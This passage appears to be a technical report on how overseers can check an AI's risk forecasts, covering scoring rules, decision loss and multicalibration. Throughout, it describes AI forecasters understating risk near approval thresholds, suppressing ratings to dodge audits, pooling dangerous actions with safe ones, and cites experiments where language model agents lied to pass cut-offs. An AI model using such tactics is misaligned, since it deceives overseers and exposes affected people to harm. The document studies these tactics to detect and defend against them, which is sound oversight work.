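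Hudson tested the idea in a simulation with eight actions, eight possible outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A simulated decision maker favoured actions with better forecasts, and the training deliberately let the forecasting models learn from their influence on its choices. Models trained with an ordinary score became the most accurate on the actions the decision maker took, so an overseer who looked only at resolved forecasts would have preferred these manipulative models. But their accuracy across all actions rose early and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With the competitive score, accuracy rose on both measures and the decision maker's results kept improving.

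In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to manipulate the decision. Competition between two slightly different forecasts from the same model removed this behaviour faster and more completely than taking away the incentive to manipulate. Hudson notes that the method still needs testing in more complex settings with real data, and that the theory should cover forecasters with different information.

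### When the forecast decides what gets checked

Even when the overseer approves an action, the forecast may go untested, because a data leak or a slow corruption of patient records can remain unnoticed until somebody investigates. An overseer with limited staff would naturally investigate the actions with the highest stated risk, so an AI could avoid scrutiny by stating a low risk.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed this kind of incentive in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, which studies explanations rather than forecasts of harm. A language model answers a question and then rates, from 0 to 1, how much each part of the input influenced its answer. An auditor can test a rating by changing that part a few times and counting how often the answer changes. The model receives a Brier score for each rating the auditor tests.

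Suppose the auditor tests parts in proportion to their ratings. A few tests give only a rough estimate, so even an honest rating usually loses some points. A rating of zero loses nothing because the part is never tested. Zhang and colleagues prove that rating everything at zero therefore does better than rating honestly if at least two parts have some influence but don't always change the answer. A bonus for each rating tested creates the opposite problem, since the model can gain by rating parts above zero when they have no influence.

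If the chance of a test doesn't depend on the ratings, honest reporting is again the single best strategy. A compromise is to reserve part of the budget, the "floor", for tests assigned regardless of the ratings. Zhang and colleagues calculated the best strategy for an idealised agent on 4,000 cases. When tests were assigned in proportion to the ratings, the agent reported 63.1% of the parts honestly and reported zero for the other 36.9%. When tests were independent of the ratings, it was always honest, and a floor of 10% was enough to make about 98% of its reports honest.

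The researchers also tested five language models: Qwen3.7-Max, Qwen3.7-Plus, Qwen3.6-Plus, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. When shown the expected reward for each possible report, the models overwhelmingly chose to suppress under proportional testing and to be honest under independent testing. They adapted much less when they had only a description of the testing rule and had to work out the rewards.

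The 10% figure would not carry over to rare harms. Suppose every action has a risk *q*, the overseer sees one outcome per investigation, and an AI that forecasts zero risk for every action faces only the investigations in the floor. Its average penalty per investigation is *q*. An honest AI's is slightly lower, at *q*(1 − *q*), but it faces the full budget of investigations. The honest AI therefore has a lower total penalty only if the floor is more than 1 − *q* of that budget, or more than 98% for a 2% risk. So an overseer who uses investigations to score forecasts of rare harms should choose nearly all of them without regard to the forecasts. Investigating risky-looking actions can still be worthwhile for preventing harm, as long as those investigations don't count towards the score.

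An AI can also benefit from misstating probabilities close to the approval threshold. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that state how confident they are in their contributions, where a coordinator uses only the most confident ones. Misstating a probability by *d* worsens an agent's expected Brier score by *d*², whereas being selected brings a fixed benefit. Close enough to the cut-off, that benefit always outweighs the penalty for a small lie. With a 5% threshold, for example, an AI that states 4.9% for an action it rates at 5.5% worsens its expected score by only 0.000036.

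In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, language model agents raised their stated confidence by 21.8 percentage points when it determined selection, and 95.8% of those that could pass the cut-off by lying did so. Adding a Brier score reduced the increase to 7 points, but 51.6% still lied to pass the cut-off. The researchers propose paying agents to offset the benefit of selection and checking contributions at random, including those that the coordinator didn't use. An overseer can't check unused actions this way, because an action that nobody took has no outcome.

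### Disappointment without deception

An overseer should rule out an innocent explanation before concluding that an AI understates the risk of the actions it wants approved. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that choosing the best-looking of several options leads to disappointment even if every estimate is unbiased, because the option that looks best is often the one whose estimate was too favourable by chance.

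In one of Smith and Winkler's examples, three options all have a true value of zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a decision maker who chooses that option and believes its estimate will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. The expected disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart, which Smith and Winkler confirmed in a 2007 correction to some of their paper's figures.

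The same thing happens with risks. Suppose the hospital can make each update in three ways, each with a real risk of 3%, and the AI's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The lowest of the three estimates averages 2.15%. If the AI always chooses the method with the lowest estimate, then after 1,000 updates the overseer would count about 30 harms where the forecasts implied 21 or 22. With ten methods to choose from, the lowest estimate would average 1.46%, and harm would be about twice as common as forecast. The AI would appear to have understated the risks of the actions it wanted to take.

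Random trials can distinguish between the two explanations. If the overseer sometimes picks a method at random, the innocent gap disappears in those cases because forecast errors no longer influence the choice. If the AI deliberately understates the risk of its preferred method, the gap remains whenever that method is picked. The innocent gap should also be larger when there are more options.

Smith and Winkler recommend using Bayesian methods to adjust each estimate towards the average for similar options. If real risks average 3% with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the estimates' errors have the same standard deviation, each estimate should move halfway to the average, so 2% becomes 2.5%. After this adjustment, the lowest figure is no longer too low on average. A forecaster that states its actual belief, given everything it knows, has already made the adjustment. The innocent explanation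 therefore fits an AI that passes on raw estimates, but not one that has shown it can allow for its own errors.

*Naive calibration* (Antler and Bachi, 2026) describes a cruder correction, in which a manager finds that past estimates were on average 10% above the results and discounts the next one by 10%. Britain's Department for Transport uses this type of adjustment when it appraises large projects. However, the records usually cover only projects that went ahead, which tend to be those with favourable errors, so this method can correct for a bias that the estimates don't have.

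In Antler and Bachi's model, an entrepreneur corrects each new estimate by subtracting the average amount by which past estimates exceeded revenue. Only projects with higher estimates then go ahead, so the average gap in the records grows until it settles. Suppose a project costs 0.4 and its revenue is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The estimate is right 60% of the time and otherwise a random number in the same range. The best rule is to accept any project with an estimate above 0.33, but the entrepreneur ends up subtracting 0.1 and requiring an estimate of at least 0.5. The entrepreneur never discovers the mistake, because the records contain no outcomes for the rejected projects between 0.33 and 0.5, which would have made a profit on average. The entrepreneur could avoid the mistake by comparing estimates with results separately at each level of estimate instead of using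 one average gap.

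## What a calibrated forecast guarantees to someone who acts on it

Calibration is worth checking, even though it can hide a great deal. If forecasts are calibrated at every stated value, anyone who acts on them gets a guarantee that holds for any decision and any stakes.

### No better way to use the same forecast

To take a forecast at face value is to act as if the stated probability were the real one. If the forecasts are calibrated, no other rule that uses only the forecast does better on average. Simeone proves this in a few lines. Let *U*(*a*, *y*) be the payoff from option *a* when the outcome is *y*, and take all the cases with a stated probability of *v*. The event happens in a share *v* of them, so choosing *a* every time yields an average of

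*v* *U*(*a*, 1) + (1 − *v*) *U*(*a*, 0).

Someone who takes a calibrated forecast at face value calculates each option's average payoff over the cases with the same stated value, and picks the option with the highest average. Anyone using only the forecast can't tell these cases apart, so they must choose the same option in all of them or choose at random, and neither gives a higher average. The same is true for every other stated value, so no rule that uses only the forecast does better over the whole record.

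Foster and Vohra also proved the converse. If the forecasts are not calibrated, there is some decision for which another rule does better.

Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*, call this property "no regrets" and pair it with "no surprises", which means that users get the average payoff they calculated in advance. This is useful when outcomes take years to appear. Both properties hold for every user at once, so a hospital, its insurer and a regulator could each apply a different approval threshold to the same forecasts without telling the forecaster.

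An overseer who trusts calibrated forecasts also does at least as well on average as one who refuses every action, because refusing everything is one of the rules the guarantee covers. This lower bound depends only on the approved actions, whose outcomes the overseer can eventually check. It doesn't protect against an AI that overstates the risk of a good option.

These guarantees hold on average. An overseer might instead want a guarantee that holds with 99% probability for each action. Simeone shows that such an overseer needs a set of outcomes with a 99% chance of containing the real one, and should pick the option whose worst outcome in that set is best. The 99% has to hold for each case, not only on average.

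### The price of a pooled forecast

Applying the guarantee to the running example requires values for benefit and harm. Suppose each approved action brings a benefit of 0.05 and each serious harm brings a loss of 1. An action is then worth approving if its risk of serious harm is below 5%, which is the overseer's threshold.

If the AI states 4% for all 1,000 actions, the overseer approves them all and gets 1,000 × 0.05 − 40 = 10. If it honestly states 2% or 22% for each action, the overseer approves 900 and gets 900 × 0.05 − 18 = 27. Pooling therefore lowers the overseer's payoff by 17.

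The guarantee still holds. Knowing only the 4% forecast, the overseer could refuse everything and get 0, or approve a random half and expect 5. Taking the forecast at face value and approving everything is the best of these options, and the overseer correctly expects 10. The guarantee applies only to comparisons with other users of the same forecast, not with someone who was told what the AI knew.

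An AI that pools as many dangerous actions with safe ones as calibration allows can reduce the overseer's net gain almost to the guaranteed minimum. If it gives 158 dangerous actions and the 900 safe ones the same 4.99% forecast, the overseer approves all 1,058, for a total benefit of 52.9 and about 52.8 harms. The net gain is roughly 0.1, compared with 27 from honest forecasts.

### Calibration decision loss

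Expected calibration error counts a gap of 5 percentage points between stated probability and observed frequency the same wherever it occurs, but a user loses nothing from a gap that doesn't change a decision. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, measure the damage to decisions instead. They replace each stated probability with how often the event happened when that probability was stated, let the user decide again, and record how much the average payoff rises. The calibration decision loss is the largest such rise over all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1.

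In one example, it rains on 20% of the days with a 40% forecast and on 80% of the days with a 60% forecast, so the expected calibration error is 20 percentage points. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast chance of rain is at least 50% loses nothing from this error, because correcting the forecasts to 20% and 80% would lead to the same choices.

With the prices above, the loss for one particular overseer can be very different from the calibration error:

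| What the AI states (its other forecasts are honest) | Expected calibration error | Overseer's decision loss per 1,000 actions | Shortfall compared with honest forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% for 100 actions with a 9% risk | 0.5 points | 4 | 4 |
| 1% for 900 actions with a 2% risk | 0.9 points | 0 | 0 |
| 10% for 100 actions with a 40% risk | 3 points | 0 | 0 |
| 4% for 900 actions with a 2% risk and 100 with a 22% risk | 0 | 0 | 17 |

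Of the non-zero calibration errors in the table, only the smallest harms the overseer. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (2025) makes a similar point about weather-dependent decisions, calling good calibration essential in the range where the costs of two actions cross. The second and third errors would still hurt users with thresholds of 1.5% or 20%, which is why Hu and Wu take the maximum over all decisions. That maximum is at most twice the expected calibration error and at least its square.

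Neither a low decision loss nor a low calibration error proves that a forecaster knows what drives the events. A randomised method by Hu and Wu brings decision loss close to zero without that knowledge, just as Foster and Vohra's method passes calibration checks without it. Hu and Wu's method also reduces decision loss faster than any method can reduce expected calibration error.

### Estimating the loss from a real record

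The understated risk in the table's first row is fairly easy to detect. If the AI's 4% forecast were right, 100 such actions would produce eight or more harms only 4.8% of the time. If the real risk is 9%, they produce that many 69% of the time.

Detection is much harder if the AI never states the same probability twice, because a correction chosen in hindsight could map each forecast to its own outcome, 0 or 1, and appear to improve enormously on the original. Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026) explain this problem in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* with the example of a perfectly calibrated forecaster that states probabilities spread evenly between one third and two thirds. When the payoff depends on the squared error, the measured loss is at least 1/9 however long the record is, although the real loss is zero.

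One solution is to allow only corrections that keep the forecasts in the same order. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, propose the cutoff calibration error. For every range of stated probabilities, the analyst compares the number of harms with the number that the forecasts imply. The error is the largest gap, as a share of all cases, and it gives an upper bound on how much a user could gain from any such correction. For an overseer with a single threshold, such a correction amounts to moving the threshold.

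That covers an AI that sets its forecasts a little too low, but only part of the loss from forecasts that rank actions in the wrong order. Suppose an AI rates 500 actions at a 1% risk of harm, and 9% of them cause harm. It rates another 500 at 9%, and 1% of them cause harm. An overseer who trusts these forecasts gets −20. Moving the threshold can raise this only to 0, by approving everything or nothing, while fully correcting the forecasts would yield 20. Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues prove that the loss can be measured if only order-preserving corrections, or some generalisations of them, are allowed. It can't be measured if every correction that changes gradually with the forecast is allowed.

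Bairaktari and colleagues change how the overseer acts rather than restrict the corrections. If the overseer rounds 4.37% to 4% before deciding, many cases share one number, and a correction chosen in hindsight can no longer treat them separately. The overseer fully controls the rounding, whereas limiting the corrections requires an assumption about how the AI errs. Their measure, soft-binned calibration decision loss, builds on a variant of this idea and needs close to the smallest possible amount of data. With the best earlier measure of this kind, halving the estimation error took about eight times as many forecasts. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) offers another measure that limits the harm to decisions and that an analyst can estimate from a finite record.

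Some popular calibration measures are easy to estimate but miss errors at the threshold. Smooth calibration error gives almost the same weight to forecasts that are close together, so opposite errors in neighbouring forecasts cancel. Suppose harm follows 9% of 500 actions rated at 4.9% and 1% of 500 rated at 5.1%. The smooth error is close to zero, since moving every forecast by 0.1 points, to 5%, would make the record perfectly calibrated. But the overseer approves the 500 actions rated at 4.9%, which are the more harmful group, and gets −20.

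*The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme case where the smooth error is as small as one likes and the user's loss is as large as possible. Adding random noise to each forecast before acting on it restores a guarantee. If the overseer adds a random amount of up to 1 percentage point in either direction, the −20 becomes about −2, because the AI's tiny adjustments no longer determine which actions go through.

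### Acting on partly calibrated forecasts

Full calibration is unrealistic when there are many possible outcomes, because the analyst has to check every combination of stated probabilities. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, give the example of a service that predicts skin diseases from images and sells its forecasts to healthcare providers with different treatments and priorities. The data needed to calibrate the whole forecast can grow exponentially with the number of diseases.

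Their alternative, decision calibration, starts from a chosen set of users. For each user and each decision rule in the set, the average loss calculated from the forecasts must equal the actual average loss. Users in the set then know their average loss in advance, and none of them would do better on average with another member's rule. If each user chooses among a limited number of options, the amount of data needed grows only polynomially. The researchers warn that the guarantee applies to averages, not individual decisions, and doesn't cover rules that use anything besides the forecast.

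When an overseer can only approve or refuse actions, forecasts meet the requirement if the mean forecast matches the frequency of harm among approved actions and among refused ones. This test is weak if it covers only one approval threshold. Suppose the AI states 3% for 900 actions with a 2% risk and 4% for 100 actions with a 13% risk. The overseer approves them all and correctly expects 31 harms, so the payoff is 19, as the overseer calculated. Refusing the actions rated at 4% would have raised the payoff to 27. Requiring the same match at a threshold of 3.5% would reveal the error.

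Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, study how a cautious user should act on a guarantee of this kind. They look for the rule with the best average payoff in the worst situation that the guarantee allows. If the forecasts are decision calibrated for that user, the best rule is to trust them. Trusting them yields the same average payoff in every situation that the guarantee allows, including the one where the forecasts are exactly right and no other rule does better.

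Under a weaker guarantee, the cautious choice can be to approve even actions that the AI rates as risky. Suppose the AI states 2% for 900 actions and 22% for 100, and the overseer knows only that the overall average of 4% is right. The 22% group might be harmless and the other group riskier than stated. Trusting the forecasts, and so approving only the 900 actions rated at 2%, could then yield as little as 5. Approving all 1,000 yields 10 for certain, so a cautious overseer should do that. If the overseer also knew that the average was right among the actions rated below 5%, trusting the forecasts would yield 27 for certain.

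Kiyani and colleagues tested a cautious rule with a small neural network on two datasets. The rule did better than trusting the forecasts when conditions changed in ways that the guarantee allowed, and only slightly worse when no such change occurred.

### Overseers with information of their own

The guarantee covers only decision rules that use the forecast alone. Overseers usually have other information, and combining it with a calibrated forecast may lead to poor decisions.

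Suppose an engineer at the hospital looks at each proposal before seeing the AI's forecast and is either calm or worried. The AI's forecasts are calibrated, and the engineer's worry is a reasonable signal too, since harm follows 5% of the worrying actions and 4% of the others. The two signals together give these real risks:

| | Engineer calm | Engineer worried |
|---|---|---|
| AI states 3% | 300 actions, 1% risk | 100 actions, 9% risk |
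| AI states 7% | 100 actions, 13% risk | 100 actions, 1% risk |

Trusting the AI alone yields 8. A sensible person would combine the signals so that a higher stated risk or more worry never makes approval more likely. The best rule of that kind approves only the 300 actions in the first cell and yields 12. The best possible rule yields 16, but few people would think of trying it, because it approves worrying actions when the stated risk is 7% and refuses them when it is 3%.

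Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, prove that there are infinitely many situations where the AI is perfectly calibrated and the person's confidence rises with the real probability, but every sensible rule falls short of the best one. This can happen even when the AI states the exact probability given all the information it has, because the person may have other information.

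One proposed remedy is human alignment, which requires that whenever the person and the AI are both at least as confident in one case as in another, the event is at least as likely in the first case. Some sensible decision rule is then the best possible. If alignment holds only approximately, the best sensible rule falls short of the best possible rule by an amount at most proportional to the violation. Calibrating the AI separately at each level of the person's confidence is enough to achieve alignment. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) adds that perfect alignment makes the best rule quicker to learn.

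*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) tested the idea on 703 people with a card game. In each of 24 rounds, the game drew one card from a pile of 65 red and black cards. Participants saw 21 cards from the pile, guessed the colour of the drawn card and stated their confidence. They then saw the AI's probability that the card was red and could change their guess. They gained a point, worth £0.12, for each correct guess and lost a point for each wrong one.

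The AI was calibrated by design because, for each probability it stated, half of the piles had a higher share of red cards and half had a correspondingly lower share. The researchers varied alignment by choosing which 21 cards people saw. In the least aligned group, the selection favoured black cards when the pile was redder than the AI's figure and red cards when it was blacker, so people got the wrong impression of whether the figure was too high or too low. The largest violation of alignment in this group was 0.20, compared with 0.06 in a group that saw an unbiased selection and 0.10 in a group that saw a selection with the opposite bias.

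When people's first guess was not the pile's majority colour, those in the two better-aligned groups ended up with the right colour at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the least aligned group. But the groups had seen different cards, which makes the comparison less reliable. A fourth group saw cards selected in the same way as the least aligned group's, but the researchers had recalibrated the AI probabilities for each level of human confidence, using data from 302 of the participants. Recalibration reduced the largest violation to 0.12 and improved final guesses by only about 2 percentage points. The evidence for that improvement was strong when people's first guess was right and weak when it was wrong.

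An aggregate calibration check would have ranked the least aligned group best, because the AI's measured calibration error was 0.036 in that group, compared with 0.055 and 0.090 in the two better-aligned groups.

People may also learn more from a miscalibrated forecast than from a calibrated one. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged how likely it was that white blood cells in images were cancerous. They practised with a model that was right 94% of the time, then took a test without it. Those who had seen the model's original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy, reduced their own calibration error (the reliability term of the Brier score) from about 0.063 to 0.041. Those who had seen recalibrated probabilities did not improve. The experiment did not test how well people make decisions while they can see the forecasts.

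### Which decision-based checks detect pooling

The most direct check for plain miscalibration near the approval threshold is the decision loss, computed with the weights the overseer gives to each kind of error. If forecasts rarely repeat, they are rounded first. The cutoff calibration error also works when the AI shifts its forecasts in one direction. Smooth calibration error can miss opposite errors on either side of the threshold when stated probabilities are close together. Decision calibration at a single threshold can miss errors that cancel among the approved actions.

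None of these measures can detect pooling from forecasts and outcomes alone, because a pooled record looks exactly like that of an honest forecaster who knew less. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) calls the part they miss the "grouping loss", which is zero where a stated probability covers only one kind of case. The grouping loss accounts for all 17 in the priced example.

In *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?*, Feng, Qian and Tang (2025) point out that decision loss compares a forecaster only with a corrected version of itself. Their "informativeness gap" is instead the largest advantage that one forecaster has over another across all decisions of a standard size. For calibrated forecasters, they prove that it is enough to try each possible threshold.

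If the benefit of an approved action equals the threshold in the running example, honest forecasts yield 9 more than pooled ones at a threshold of 3%, 18 more at 4%, 17 more at 5% and 12 more at 10%. They yield nothing extra at 22% or above, because the overseer would approve everything anyway. An analyst can estimate this difference from a reasonable number of forecasts and outcomes, but only with a second forecaster that separates at least some of the cases the AI has pooled.

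## Checking calibration separately on the cases that matter

Pooled forecasts pass every check that averages over all the cases with the same stated probability, but they may fail a check that separates those cases. An overseer who has a description, forecast and outcome for each action can use the descriptions to sort the actions into groups and check each group separately.

### Calibration within a group

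Let *g* be 1 for actions in a chosen group and 0 for all others. A forecaster is conditionally calibrated in that group if, for every value *v* that it states there,

E[*y* | *p* = *v*, *g* = 1] = *v*.

This is the ordinary definition of calibration with one more condition. To test it, the overseer adds up the stated probabilities in the group and compares the total with the number of harms. If the forecasts are right and the outcomes are independent, the difference has a variance of Σ*p*(1 − *p*), so the gap in standard deviations is

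*z* = Σ(*y* − *p*) / √(Σ*p*(1 − *p*)).

In the running example, the AI states a 4% risk for all 1,000 actions, but 100 of them have a real risk of 22%. If the overseer can identify those 100, it can check them separately. The forecasts predict 4 harms among them, with a standard deviation of 1.96, but about 22 occur, roughly nine standard deviations more than predicted. Among the other 900, the forecasts predict 36 harms and about 18 occur. These errors cancel when all 1,000 actions are checked together, but checking the two groups separately reveals both.

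The overseer doesn't need to identify the dangerous actions exactly. In a group of 300 actions that includes all the dangerous ones, the forecasts predict 12 harms and about 26 occur, which is four standard deviations above the forecast. In a group of 500, the gap shrinks to 2.3 standard deviations because the group includes more safe actions.

### Choosing the groups

The most useful groups to check are those where a misstatement would do the most damage or benefit the forecaster most. An overseer could start by separately checking high-stakes actions, such as those that could affect patients or involve more than a certain sum of money. Irreversible actions are also worth checking separately because nobody can undo a wrong approval. Some agent systems, such as Magentic-UI, label actions by whether they can be undone, so the overseer may already have this information.

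A small misstatement near the approval threshold can change the decision, but it is hard to detect from outcomes. If an AI states a 4.9% risk for actions that it rates at 5.5%, the overseer needs the outcomes of about 8,300 such actions for an 80% chance of noticing. Counting the forecasts just above and just below the threshold can give an earlier warning. If 60 actions have a stated risk between 4.5% and 5% and only five have one between 5% and 5.5%, the AI may be lowering forecasts to get under the 5% threshold. It could also be redesigning risky proposals until they are just safe enough, which the overseer would welcome, so the imbalance is only a reason to look more closely.

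The overseer should define the groups before seeing the outcomes, and should not rely on the AI's labels, because the AI can label its dangerous actions "routine".

An AI that knows the groups can still pool dangerous actions with safe ones within each group, but only if the group has enough safe actions. At a threshold of 5%, each dangerous action needs about 5.7 safe ones. If the irreversible actions consist of 100 dangerous and 200 safe ones, the AI can hide only 35 of the dangerous ones, and it can't use the 700 safe actions outside the group to hide the rest.

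### Forecast errors and the forecaster's gain

The sharpest test for shading groups actions by what the forecaster gains from approval. The gain might be a reward for finishing a task, or computing time that the AI saves by taking a shortcut. An honest forecaster has no reason to be more optimistic about actions that benefit it, so its errors should be unrelated to its gain. The overseer can test this with a regression,

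*y* − *p* = α + β × gain + noise.

If the forecasts are calibrated at every level of gain, α and β are both zero. A positive β means that the more the AI has to gain, the more harm exceeds the forecast. Economists have used this type of regression to test whether banks understate their risks when they benefit from doing so.

Suppose the AI's gain from approval is spread evenly from 0 to 10 units over 1,000 actions. It states a 4% risk for all of them, but the real risk rises steadily from 2% where it gains nothing to 6% where it gains the most. The record is perfectly calibrated overall. If the overseer approves actions with a stated risk below 5%, it wrongly approves the quarter with the largest gains, where the real risk is above 5%. The regression slope β is 0.4 percentage points per unit of gain, about 1.9 times its standard error. With 2,000 actions, β would be 2.6 times its standard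 error, enough for an 84% chance of detection in a one-sided test at the 5% level. The regression detects the pattern more reliably than a simple comparison of high-gain and low-gain actions, where the gap would be only 1.6 standard errors with 1,000 actions.

A positive β does not prove intent, because the actions with the largest gains may also be the most novel, and the AI may sincerely underestimate their risks. Adding the type of action to the regression helps if the overseer has recorded it. A better test is to randomize the gain, for example by rewarding the AI for approval on a random half of its proposals. Novel actions should then be equally common in both halves, so a remaining link between gain and error would suggest that the incentive caused it.

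### Why not to group by outcome

After an accident, people naturally look back at the forecasts for actions that went wrong, which makes honest forecasts look bad. If the AI in the running example had honestly stated 2% or 22%, about 40 actions would have caused harm, 18 of them with a forecast of 2% and 22 with a forecast of 22%. The forecasts for these 40 actions would average 13%, although all of them caused harm, and an AI that stated 90% for everything would look much better.

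Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) point out in *Forecaster's Dilemma* that if people judge forecasts only after catastrophes, forecasters benefit from predicting a catastrophe every time. One of their examples is the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. An Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter in 2012 for not warning the public, and the Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

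Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, considers a supermarket that forecasts the average sales of each item. Every item that sold nothing on a given day had a forecast above zero, so a manager who checks only those items will conclude that the forecasts are too high, even if they are perfectly calibrated. Tichy recommends grouping items by forecast and comparing each forecast with the average outcome.

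Grouping cases by forecast, or by any other feature known in advance, is safe because an honest forecaster already had that information when making the forecast. An overseer can therefore run these checks on approved actions alone, provided that approval depended only on the forecast and other facts the AI had. If the overseer also refused some actions because an engineer had private doubts, the approved ones may turn out safer than an honest AI predicted.

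Giving more weight to bad outcomes causes a milder version of the same problem. If the overseer uses the Brier score but counts each harmful outcome ten times, an AI that believes the risk is 4% gets its best expected score by stating 29%. The overseer can safely give more weight to irreversible actions, because neither the AI's forecast nor the outcome affects which actions are irreversible.

For amounts such as costs, proper weighted scores can put the emphasis on extreme values. The threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score is

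∫ *w*(*z*) (*F*(*z*) − 1{*y* ≤ *z*})² d*z*,

where *F*(*z*) is the stated probability of an outcome of at most *z*, and 1{*y* ≤ *z*} is 1 if the outcome was at most *z* and 0 otherwise. The weight *w* depends on the cut-off *z* and not on what happened. An overseer worried about overruns above £300,000 would set it to 1 above that amount and 0 below. Every action still counts, including those with no overrun, so a false alarm costs the forecaster something.

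Lerch and colleagues demonstrated the difference in a simulation. Outcomes follow a standard normal distribution overall, and a perfect forecaster knows part of what determines each one. An "extremist" has the same knowledge but adds 2.5 to every forecast. A third forecaster knows only the overall distribution. Lower scores are better:

| Score | Perfect | Overall distribution only | Extremist |
|---|---|---|---|
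| All outcomes | 0.46 | 0.57 | 2.05 |
| Only the highest 5% of outcomes | 0.96 | 1.48 | 0.79 |
| All outcomes, weighted towards high cut-offs | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.575 |

The extremist wins only when the evaluation leaves out the other 95% of outcomes.

Not every proper weighted score suits an overseer. Allen, Bhend and colleagues (2022) compare several in *Weighted verification tools to evaluate univariate and multivariate forecasts for high-impact weather*. The outcome-weighted score only compares how far an outcome exceeds the limit with the part of the forecast above that limit. An AI could therefore greatly understate the chance of exceeding the limit without worsening its score, unless the overseer adds a Brier score for that chance. Allen and colleagues recommend the threshold-weighted score, or a variant that coincides with it for a simple limit. They also adapt the PIT histogram so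 that it can show only extreme outcomes without discrediting honest forecasts. Like the tail calibration check, the adapted histogram compares each outcome with the part of its forecast beyond the limit.

Weighted scores don't make rare events more informative. In simulations by Lerch and colleagues, tests with the ordinary logarithmic score often distinguished a right forecast from a wrong one better than tests with weighted scores did. The Neyman–Pearson lemma helps explain why. When one of two forecasts is the true distribution, the most powerful test compares the probabilities the two forecasts assigned to the whole record, and a test with the logarithmic score comes close to doing that.

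### Multicalibration

Checking a few groups one feature at a time leaves gaps. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, give the example of a classifier that accepts only black men and white women. It accepts half of all men, half of all women, half of all black people and half of all white people, so it looks fair on race and on gender. Forecasts of harm can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the AI states 4% for 1,000 actions, divided equally among four kinds with these real risks:

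| | Hospital's own system | Supplier's system |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | 7% | 1% |
| Irreversible | 1% | 7% |

Each row and each column averages 4%, so the AI is calibrated for irreversible actions and for suppliers' systems. But its forecasts are wrong for all four combinations, and the overseer approves 500 actions with a risk above the 5% threshold.

Multicalibration requires forecasts to be calibrated within every group in a large collection, including groups that overlap. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced it to prevent discrimination, such as by a lender that assigns everyone in a poor community the community's average chance of repaying a loan. The lender's forecasts are calibrated for that community, but its creditworthy members can't get loans. The lender has pooled them with riskier borrowers, just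 as a forecaster can pool dangerous actions with safe ones.

Their definition allows for a small error, α. Within each group in the collection, the average real risk among cases given the same stated probability must be within α of that probability, after excluding at most a fraction α of the group. The collection might contain every group that a short decision tree can pick out, or every group defined by a combination of up to four features. A richer collection gives an AI fewer places to hide dangerous actions.

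They also give an algorithm that finds and repairs violations. It works roughly as follows:

1. Start with some forecast for every case. The algorithm starts at 50%, but an overseer could start with the AI's forecasts.
2. Divide each group into categories of cases with nearly the same current forecast, and ignore categories that are too small to judge.
3. Compare the average forecast in a category with how often the event happened there.
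4. If the gap is too large, shift every forecast in that category by the size of the gap, without going below 0 or above 100%.
5. Repeat until no category needs a correction.

In the running example, the AI states 4% for every action. Suppose the collection includes a group made up of the 100 dangerous actions. Harm follows 22% of them, so the algorithm raises their forecasts by 18 points. When it next checks the whole record, only the 900 safe actions still have a forecast of 4%. Harm follows 2% of those, so the algorithm lowers their forecasts by 2 points. After these two corrections, the forecasts match those an honest AI would have given.

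The process has to end because each correction reduces the total squared distance between the forecasts and the real risks by at least a fixed amount, and that distance can't fall below zero. If every group contains at least a share γ of all cases, the number of corrections is at most proportional to 1/(α⁴γ). This bound doesn't depend on the number of groups, though the search for a violation takes longer when there are more of them.

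The algorithm chooses which categories to examine based on earlier results, so it could fit chance patterns in the record. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limit this by having the algorithm submit its current average for each category. It receives only confirmation that the average is close enough or, if it isn't, an approximate correction. They add random noise to these answers so that no single case affects them much.

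Their measure sorts forecasts into narrow ranges, which also closes a loophole. Without the ranges, an AI might state 3.91% once, 3.92% once and so on, leaving too few cases at any one value to test.

More demanding calibration needs more data. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) measures the error as the largest value, over all groups, of

Σ |E[*g* × 1{*p* = *v*} × (*v* − *y*)]|,

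where the sum runs over every stated value *v*. The pooled forecasts in the running example have an error of 1.8 percentage points by this measure, because a tenth of the cases are off by 18 points. To produce forecasts with an error of at most ε, a learner needs about 1/ε³ cases, compared with 1/ε² for ordinary calibration. Leaving aside constants and logarithmic factors, an error of 1 percentage point takes a million cases instead of 10,000. The number of groups adds only a logarithmic factor. For a small, fixed set of groups the requirement drops back to 1/ε², since the learner can estimate the average outcome for each combination of groups.

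Like expected calibration error, this measure gives little weight to a large gap on a few cases. An overseer who cares about a small group should therefore look at the gap within that group, as Hébert-Johnson and colleagues do in their definition.

### Finding the worst group when there are too many to list

Ten yes/no features define 59,049 groups if each feature can be set to yes, set to no or ignored. Twenty features define about 3.5 billion. A computer can easily go through the groups for ten features, but each additional feature triples the work.

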